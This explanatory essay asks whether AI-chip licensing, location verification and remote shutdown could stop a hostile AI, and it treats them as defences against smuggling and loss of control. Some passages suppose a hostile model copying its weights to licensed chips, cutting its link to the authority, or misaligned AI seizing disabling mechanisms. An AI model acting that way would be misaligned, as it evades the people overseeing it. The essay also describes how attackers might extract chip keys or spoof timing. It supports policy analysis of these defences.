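# Disabling AI chips by authorization instead of by whether the AI is hostile

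## What a switch on a chip can and cannot recognize

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for training and running large AI models, also called an accelerator or GPU. Several groups of researchers have proposed AI chips that someone other than the owner could stop. Some would run only with a valid license, some would prove where they are, and some would obey a shutdown command from outside. Many of these designs were first meant to counter smuggling, but more recently people have discussed them as a way to stop an AI system that has turned against its makers. A switch of this kind responds to whether a chip has permission to run, and it cannot directly detect whether the model on the chip is dangerous.

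### Models and the chips they run on

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and every later use of the model is another computation that reads them. Anyone who gets the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. A chip is a physical object that sits in one building, does a limited amount of work per second, and can't be copied over the internet.

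That contrast is the main reason governments look to hardware to control AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case. Computing power, or "compute", is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at once. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end data center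 AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips as of 2023, so a rule about them would affect few others.

Little of this carries over to the model. Sastry and colleagues score a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability, and they note that an inspector who finds an AI data center still does not know which models it hosts. Instruments inside the chip do not help much, because a chip receives a sequence of very low-level instructions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power draw. Signals like these measure how much arithmetic a chip does and roughly what sort, which can help to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. They do not show what the arithmetic is for, since a model plans a break-in and proofreads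 a novel by the same multiplication of large tables of numbers. Sastry and colleagues write in a footnote that "there is no mechanism that differentiates 'good AI' from 'bad AI.'" They say hardware controls can raise the cost of training, delay deployment or rule out particular kinds of training.

### Three tests for a distinguishing feature

*Authorization* is permission for a chip or its holder to compute, and the proof of it may be a license, an approved location or a place on an approved list. A *hostile system* is an AI system that acts, or would act, against the people responsible for it or against others, whatever hardware it runs on. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or overseers intend. It is the usual explanation for hostility that no human ordered, but a system can be misaligned without being hostile, or hostile without being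 misaligned. For example, a model that flatters its users because flattery scored well in training is misaligned but mostly harmless. If a criminal tells a model to write malware and it complies, the model is hostile even though it is doing what its operator intends.

A mechanism that disables only some systems must be able to detect a feature that distinguishes them from the rest. The intended targets must have this distinguishing feature (coverage), other systems must lack it (specificity), and the targets must not be able to get rid of it easily (durability).

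Disabling chips that lack authorization works well against smuggling. The licensing authority, meaning whoever holds the keys that sign licenses and decides who receives them, gives licenses to lawful owners but will not knowingly issue one for a smuggled chip, and the smuggler cannot forge one. The government objects to a smuggled chip because nobody authorized its holder to have it, so lack of authorization is exactly what the switch needs to detect.

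Whether a hostile AI would be running on unauthorized chips is an empirical question, and there are several reasons to doubt it. One is that the switch may not cover the most capable models. Training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, can take more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and only a handful of companies work at that scale. If a highly capable model turns out to be misaligned, it will most likely be in a data center whose chips any authority would have licensed. Sastry and colleagues argue that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company runs only internally, where the model can more easily reach private code and its own weights.

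Specificity looks weak because a weather service with lapsed paperwork or a broken network link also lacks authorization, and it has harmed nobody. Unauthorized status is durable for a smuggled chip but not for a model, which can move to other chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. If a hostile model began on unlicensed hardware and copied its weights to rented, licensed machines, the new copy would be running on authorized chips. Similarly, a car immobilizer stops a thief who has no key but not an owner who drives drunk.

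How serious these doubts are depends on where hostile systems run, who ends up without a license, and whether the authority can learn anything about the model before it signs.

### Signatures, nonces, firmware and attestation

The proposals rest on a few standard tools of computer security, none of them new and none specific to AI.

A *public-key signature* lets one party prove that it wrote a message. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if somebody with the private key produced *s* from exactly that *m*, so changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. Working out the private key from the public one is practically impossible with today's computers. A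 manufacturer can therefore put the authority's public key into every chip it sells, which lets the chip check the authority's messages without letting the chip's owner forge them.

A valid signature does not show that a message is recent. An owner could record last month's license and feed it to the chip again every month. To prevent this, the chip generates a random number that is used only once, called a *nonce*, sends it to the authority, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. The recording contains an old nonce, so the chip rejects it. The side that needs proof that a message is recent picks the nonce, so in a location check an outside server picks it and the chip signs it.

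*Firmware* is the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its basic operation. Manufacturers can update it after sale, so they can quickly add a license check to chips that already exist. An owner who could install his own firmware could remove the check just as quickly. *Secure boot* guards against this by checking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware when the chip powers on. The chip will not start firmware that lacks the signature. O'Gara and colleagues describe chip licensing as closely related to secure boot. Both require a valid signature before the chip will operate.

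In *attestation*, a chip uses its own private key to sign a statement that it sends to an outside party. The statement gives the chip's identity and the firmware or software it is running, usually as a short digital fingerprint, and includes a nonce supplied by that party. A remote regulator can then confirm that a particular chip runs an approved program. A fingerprint can even identify a particular file of model weights, but it contains no information about how that model will behave.

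All of this depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if an owner can read the key out, he can load it onto a second chip elsewhere, and that chip can respond to the authority's queries in place of the one he has moved.

### What the proposals were meant to stop

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. When it revised the rules in October 2023, the Commerce Department asked the public for technical ways to keep exported chips from working together in numbers large enough to train powerful models. Two think-tank reports appeared in January 2024.

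*Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in January 2024, proposed a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip to address smuggling. The paper argued that export controls had to be broad to work at all, which hurt American firms, and that smugglers were getting chips through anyway. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, the license was current. Much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to verify the chips in its own data centers. Commercial versions do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and the paper estimates that hardening them would take 18 months to 4 years. The harms listed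 at the start of its summary are things people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

RAND's report of the same month, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, also dealt with export-controlled chips. O'Gara and colleagues credit it with proposing licenses as a tool of AI governance and with the "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data freely with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The slow outside connection makes it hard for an owner to join many groups into one machine for large-scale training.

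*Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), a Wired article on the CNAS proposal, quotes Fist on a more ambitious use of licenses, under which a developer could deploy a model only after it scored above some threshold on an evaluation, such as one for safety. This is the best answer to the doubts above, because such a license would carry some evidence about the model. The chip would still check only the license's signature, however, and the evidence would be only as good as the evaluation, which would be finished before the chip received anything.

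In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed what they called hardware-based remote enforcement. A regulator would periodically renew a license on the chip, and a chip with an expired license would stop or slow down. The aim was to prevent reckless or malicious AI development in general, and they used export controls as their example. They warned that malicious actors, or even misaligned AI systems, might take over the disabling mechanism and use it against computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering people. They would consider building such a mechanism, if at all, only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

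Later designs added purposes. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024) targeted unregulated training of dangerous models and proposed adding licensing to existing chips by firmware update, possibly within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small circuits across future chips, each of which would check for current authorization. One case it is meant to address is a leading laboratory finding that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. People at the laboratory would make that discovery, and the authority could then stop signing licenses for everybody. The chips would not need to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, but the harmless systems would stop as well.

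Policy work still centered on exports. In December 2024, CNAS urged the Commerce Department to define security features that would exempt a chip from new export restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues cite loss of control over AI as one reason for hardware mechanisms, but they consider misuse and military use clearer and more immediate risks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, most clearly assigns different measures to different threats. It names three threats: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that slip out of human control. It treats features that report a chip's location as part of the effort to keep chips away from rogue actors, and protecting model weights from theft as a separate task. For loss of control, the technical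 work it lists is research into making AI systems follow instructions, with no mention of chip firmware.

By September 2026, public discussion was blurring the distinction between checking a chip's authorization and detecting a hostile AI. In a week when several Anthropic researchers had warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity, Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, described the emergency controls that companies were building and presented the licensed chip of 2024 as "the proposed ultimate kill switch". The other controls in the article work differently. For example, OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The monitor collects evidence about the agent's conduct, however imperfect, while a license check collects none. The chip is also not close to ready.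 In April 2026, Ansari placed enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms in his survey.

### The three mechanisms compared

Licenses and shutdown commands differ most when somebody cuts the connection between the chip and the authority, an obvious move for a smuggler and perhaps for a capable AI system. The license still expires because it needs no further message, but a shutdown command can't reach the chip.

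| Mechanism | What it reads | What it does | With communication cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chip | A signed license for that chip, and a meter of the work done under it | Stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out | The chip runs until the allowance is gone, then stops or slows |
| Location verification | The chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, and the delay before it arrives | Estimates where the chip is; in most designs a license or a command does the stopping | The authority gets no new estimate and may assume the worst; the chip runs on unless something else stops it |
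| Remote disablement | A signed shutdown command | Stops or slows the chip when the command arrives | The command never arrives, and the chip runs on |

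## Licenses that run out: how a chip stops without renewed permission

A licensed chip stops unless its license is renewed. The authority doesn't have to find the chip or get a message to it, which is why licensing appeals to people who worry about smuggled hardware. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a license, a meter and a throttling action. The license is a small digital file that the chip reads, and it grants an amount of computing. The meter counts the computing done, and the throttling action slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the limit. This license is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad, though a government could issue both to the same buyer.

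James Petrie, who also co-wrote the report by O'Gara and colleagues, has published two detailed designs. His 2024 design is firmware that manufacturers could load onto chips they have already sold. His 2025 design builds the license check into the circuits of future chips.

### A license check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a licensing scheme meant to be the simplest that could work. Each license is a file containing its own ID, the ID of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles it permits (ticks of the signal that keeps the chip's circuits in step). The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the matching public key is stored in the chip's firmware. The chip only starts firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the owner can't replace the public key with his own.

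The chip then works through these steps:

1. It powers on and completes secure boot.
2. It looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. It checks that the device ID in the license matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not a negative number, for instance), and that the signature is valid.
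4. If no license passes, it sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until a valid license arrives.
5. If a license passes, it records the license ID as used and then adds the permitted cycles to its meter.
6. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
7. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and goes back to step 2.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one license on several chips, and the license ID prevents him from reusing it on the same chip. Because the chip accepts only IDs higher than the last one it used, an owner who loads license 12 before license 11 can never use license 11. In step 5, the chip records the license as used before it adds the cycles, so if the power fails in between, the owner loses a license. In the reverse order, he would get the cycles and could still use the license again.

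All of this depends on memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has such memory, since it already has to store the oldest firmware version it may accept. For a chip without it, he proposes instead that the chip generate a request containing random data at every start, for the regulator to sign.

Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track how long a chip has been in use, which is simple to regulate. The alternatives O'Gara and colleagues list are arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, data passing between chips, and energy. Some of these give a little information about the kind of work a chip is doing. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests a computation spread over many of them. A regulator who metered that traffic could therefore ration large training runs and leave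 smaller jobs mostly alone. Petrie gives up this selectivity for simplicity because he aims only to turn chips on or off. Under his meter, an hour of weather simulation uses up as much of a license as an hour of training at the same clock speed.

### How long a license lasts

The sample license in the 2024 paper permits 10^15 cycles. At a clock speed of about 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, the time it buys is

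10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip that runs around the clock needs a new license about once a week. It needs them more often if the owner switches it off, because this design discards any unused allowance when the chip loses power. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use around 14,700 licenses a day. Petrie expects software to handle most of the reporting and license entry. An owner whose chips have no internet connection could collect the chips' device IDs and apply through a web portal or by email.

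The one-week license length can be changed, and one reason to lengthen it is that a chip may have limited room to record used licenses. The more secure way to record them is to burn tiny fuses that the chip can never restore, but Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, 100 fuses last 680 days at 6.8 days per license. Making them last five years would require licenses of about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

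A chip with a long license keeps running after the authority has stopped signing new ones. Owners could also save up licenses as insurance against a halt. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that each chip attest that it has used its earlier licenses before the regulator issues more. But he also wants to spare owners constant renewals, so the authority has to decide how much running time to grant in advance.

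### Thousands of checks on one chip

A firmware check is quick to deploy but comparatively easy to defeat. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, and rate the firmware version as easy to implement but low in resistance to tampering. Petrie similarly says that his own design, without changes to the hardware, remains open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

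*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is his attempt at a stronger design. It would place thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block generates its own 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces, which go to the authority, probably through the owner. For each nonce, the authority signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the signature and adds the licensed number of operations to its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

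That share has to be something the chip can't do without. Some blocks might add numbers, and others might route data packets left or right according to the first digit of their address. These jobs are trivial, but when part of a chip fails to do them, errors spread into the rest of the computation and spoil the result.

The nonces replace the firmware design's record of used licenses. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any previously approved license at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. His inputs of 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses a day for five years, actually give 3.65 trillion, which makes a match ten times less likely. Nonces also prevent owners from hoarding license files, since the authority can't sign a license until the block has produced its nonce. An owner could build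 up allowance inside the blocks, but only as much as the authority had agreed to sign, and he would lose it all if the chip lost power.

The largest part of each block is the circuit that verifies signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

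Why so many? In computer security the defender usually has the harder job, because he has to stop every attack while the attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this. The attacker now has to defeat block after block without damaging the working circuits next to them, and the lock holds as long as enough blocks survive to spoil the computation. Suppose someone finds a way past a block that works 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent and he needs all 10,000 to succeed, his chance of unlocking the chip is

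0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. Then he has to start again on the next chip.

That calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat every block, but the paper is inconsistent about this. In the introduction he must circumvent every block, while in the description of the design he must disable the majority. The difference matters because the same 99.9% method would typically open about 9,990 of the 10,000 blocks, which would be enough if the chip could work around the other ten. The strength of the design therefore depends on a layout in which no small group of blocks is dispensable. Petrie calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip.

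The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently, but 10,000 copies of one circuit all have the same design flaws. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography, some that don't need random numbers, and some that compare the license with a stored secret instead of using cryptography. Mixing doesn't help if a thief steals the authority's signing keys.

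Ansari thinks a budget of 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add the kinds of protection that payment card makers have found necessary. This probably affects cost more than feasibility. Even if a protected block were ten times larger, a chip could still hold 1,000 of them in the same 0.5% of its transistors.

A bigger limitation, for anyone hoping to stop a hostile AI, is the kind of attacker these designs are meant to stop. The stated goal of the embedded design is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main adversary is a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. Ansari likewise argues that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost more than complying and, against a government, leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Those standards make sense against a covert training run, but they offer less against a model that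 already exists. Running a copy may take only a few dozen chips, so an attacker can put far more effort into each one.

### Slowing a chip to 1%

A chip can slow down instead of stopping completely when its license expires. Ansari describes a variant from RAND's January 2024 report in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal computing performance. O'Gara and colleagues add that throttling could restrict a single capability, such as memory transfers, and leave the others intact. Presumably, a slowed chip would still let a legitimate owner save his work and renew the license.

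Slowing chips to 1% of their normal speed would block training nearly as well as stopping them. A cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000, and a three-month training run would take 25 years. But a finished model could still act. If its speed fell in proportion, a model that normally writes 50 words a second would write one word every two seconds, which is slower than a person talks but fast enough to send an email or enter a command. The cluster could also run many copies at once. An authority worried about a hostile model, and not about somebody training a new one, would therefore want the chips to stop completely.

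Both the 1% variant and the full stop have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers bought licenses to unlock extra functions on Intel's Xeon server processors. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a similar arrangement could control access to computing power if manufacturers built it into future hardware, which they expect would require a regulation or a treaty. Intel On Demand is evidence that a company can sell a processor whose abilities depend on a license, but it provides little evidence about security. Intel's customers had a working processor either way and could gain some extra features by cheating, while someone who unlocked 10,000 smuggled AI chips would gain a supercomputer.

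### How close the designs are to use

When Petrie published the firmware design in April 2024, he estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, with deployment possible within a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues repeated the one-year figure in September 2025. Ansari is more cautious in his April 2026 survey. He puts both embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing on the second lowest of four levels, "requires R&D," meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He considers license checks that build on the security features already in commercial chips to be near-term, provided they don't have to withstand a government with physical access to the hardware.

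For the hardware versions, Ansari uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in service. If a leading chip company had started on the day his survey came out, the chips would be in widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034. The firmware estimate may still be right about the engineering. But only a chip manufacturer can sign the firmware, and manufacturers have had little reason to restrict their own products without a law requiring it or a reward such as permission to export.

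Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he was planning a bill to track exported chips and keep them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Infobae and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), that legislation would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

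The plan goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors. According to Infobae, that act would let the government locate chips but would not let anyone disable a diverted one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a second phase in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further features, including throttling, and could make them mandatory within two years. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which still had to pass.

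Foster's 2027 bill is so far only a stated intention, and press accounts don't specify who would issue the licenses or whether they would run out, the points that would matter most for stopping an AI system. A chip that verified its license only once, on connecting, would keep running even if the authority later decided to stop it. Both of Petrie's designs avoid this by making the permission finite.

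### What the license check reads

In the firmware design, the chip reads a device ID, a license ID, an allowance, a signature and a count of clock cycles. In the embedded design, each block reads a nonce, a signature and a count of operations. None of these inputs concerns the model's weights, prompts or outputs. If a company retrained its model and the new version turned out to be hostile, that change would not invalidate any of the chips' licenses.

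Petrie says the licensing firmware is probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limit Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not need to tell one workload from another.

Any judgment about whether to grant a license therefore has to be made before the license is signed, and Petrie mostly leaves that judgment to others. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the authorization decision out of scope in a footnote, which suggests domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as possible authorities. The 2024 paper doesn't name a regulator either, but it advises against giving the job to chip manufacturers, who might approve too many requests for fear of bad publicity. It says an application could include the owner, the location and the purpose of the computing. The purpose is the closest of these to information about the model, and the applicant supplies it.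 A developer that didn't know its model was hostile would answer honestly and receive its licenses.

The same papers contain a reply to this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that regulators could delay licenses more broadly if they learned that a frontier system had very dangerous capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their pause button on this idea, and would let an authority refuse renewals according to the current level of risk. The possibility of broad refusal is the strongest argument for licenses as a defense against hostile AI, because a model that copied itself to other licensed chips could run on them only until their licenses expired.

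But somebody has to discover the danger by other means, and the chips don't all stop at once. Suppose each chip holds one license of 10^15 cycles and the renewal dates are spread evenly. Half the chips would still be running 3.4 days after the authority stopped signing licenses, and the last would stop after 6.8 days. If owners also held three unused licenses in reserve for each chip, no chip would stop for the first 20 days, and the last would run for 27. The embedded design could stop every chip within about 12 hours if it used two licenses a day, the rate Petrie assumes in his nonce calculation. But he also recommends that licenses last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down chips whose owners have done nothing wrong.

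## Location checks: what a chip's response time proves

Under Petrie's 2024 design, an owner who applies for a license might have to say where his chip is. Location verification lets the authority check whether he is telling the truth. GPS isn't much help because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. The leading proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close by.

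### Timing a signed reply

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this method delay-based location verification. It relies on *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known places, and on the attestation keys that advanced AI chips already contain. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server picks a nonce, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
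2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometers satisfies

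*d* ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t*.

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Singapore, and a server there gets a valid reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 km away. Shenzhen, where vendors at one market reportedly sell export-controlled H100s in the open, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal needs at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

to get there and back, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler gains nothing by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward the challenge, since the forwarded message still has to make the trip.

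The reply proves only that the chip is within 500 km of Singapore, a circle that also takes in Kuala Lumpur and a good part of Sumatra. Measurements from several servers narrow this down, since the chip must lie inside every circle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 km. By the formula above, proving that a chip is within 80 km of a server requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip spends on the signature. That is demanding and requires a server nearby. The authority often needs much less precision because it only wants to rule out China, but Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion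 is most likely.

They also warn that smugglers could use private fiber and other fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could fool a server that compares the delay with what is normal for the route, but no connection can carry a signal faster than light. Radio signals travel through air at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious authority might allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. The chip that answered in 5 milliseconds would then be within 750 km of Singapore, and a chip in Shenzhen would still need more than 17 milliseconds to answer.

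### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, but the chip may still be in the building next to the server. Cables rarely run straight, networks get congested, and a busy computer may take a while to pass a message on. An owner can also add delay on purpose, for instance by sending the traffic along a roundabout route, so a slow reply is compatible with almost any location. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, because the owner can't get the delay below the time light needs to make the trip.

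The check works best when the owner has to prove that his chip is in the right place. A smuggler can hide which city his chip is in, but he can't produce the fast reply from Singapore that would clear him. The authority also needs a list of chips that ought to reply, or it won't notice the ones that don't. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry with a specific location for each chip. The authority still has to decide what to do about a chip that fails. If it refused a license after every slow reply, it would also disable the chips of honest owners with bad connections.

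The method doesn't work until someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a chip can disappear from a truck or a warehouse without failing any check. This is a serious gap, since Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. With a registry, the authority would at least learn that the chips had never come online where they should have.

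The landmark servers are another weak point. Anyone who took control of one could falsify its measurements without touching the network or the chip.

### Proving which chip answered

A timed reply locates whatever holds the private key, which may not be the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warned that an owner who extracts the key can move the chip and leave a decoy behind to answer for it. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design its protection for these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract a key.

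Their alternative needs no stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model, which a program can measure. Their program makes the chip's processors race to add 1 to a shared counter repeatedly, and records the order in which they reach it. This order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server chooses a number, called a *seed*, that determines which parts of the chip take part in each round and how long they wait, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, somebody would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the server would send one it hadn't used before, compare the result with the record and time the reply.

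Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud provider. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs. This is promising, but a real registry would have to tell apart many thousands of chips. They also don't yet know whether a chip keeps the same fingerprint after shipping, a restart or a change of temperature.

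Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the server would have to subtract from the total response time before estimating a distance. An owner could hide the extra 26 milliseconds of a round trip to Shenzhen by running the program just 0.9% faster than the server expects. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might do this by optimizing the program or overclocking the chip. A fingerprint can't reliably locate the chip it identifies until the program is much shorter or its running time is much harder to change.

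### From an H100 prototype to Fleet Intelligence

Timing with stored keys is much closer to use. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version already works on H100s. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud, so the landmarks might not need new equipment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop. It also estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to the profits of the big chip companies.

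Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay to servers that Nvidia runs. The feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100. In 2025, Nvidia also introduced a fleet-tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use the tool, which will show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips a provider has and where they are. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

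A fleet of 100,000 GPUs is about what one company may need to train a frontier model, so most of the world's AI chips are probably still outside the system. The new requirement matters mainly because Nvidia is making overseas customers accept tracking before any law requires it to. The tool gives auditors a record, and they decide what happens to a missing chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. Its text has changed considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version on June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require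 a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Location verification is one way to comply. Others include periodic on-site audits and regular statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips.

The two texts set different deadlines, all but the last counted from the day the act becomes law:

| Step | U.S. Senate text, May 2025 | U.S. House text, June 2026 |
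|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to require | None | 210 days |
| Proposed rule | None | 270 days |
| Mechanism required on exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years, then yearly for three more |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study |

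The June text also says that the act does not direct Commerce to require anything that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (A geofenced chip stops working outside an approved area.) The act does not call for location checks that need new hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States. The clause on kill switches says only that the act itself does not order them, and the next few lines leave Commerce's other powers under export law intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but it is right that a chip that fails a location check goes on computing as before.

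In another, less noticed change, the June 2026 text omits two subjects that the 2025 text told Commerce to study. One was "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, which was the closest the bill came to addressing what a chip was doing. The other was ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June 2026 text has only a general clause about other methods of preventing unauthorized use.

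The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On December 4, Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defense bill, and that the chip measures had changed only minimally. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. If it becomes law at the end of December with the June deadlines, Commerce will have until late July 2027 to report on mechanisms and until the end of 2027 to require them.

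In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that this is far too slow. By Rehman's count, stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the act passes. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

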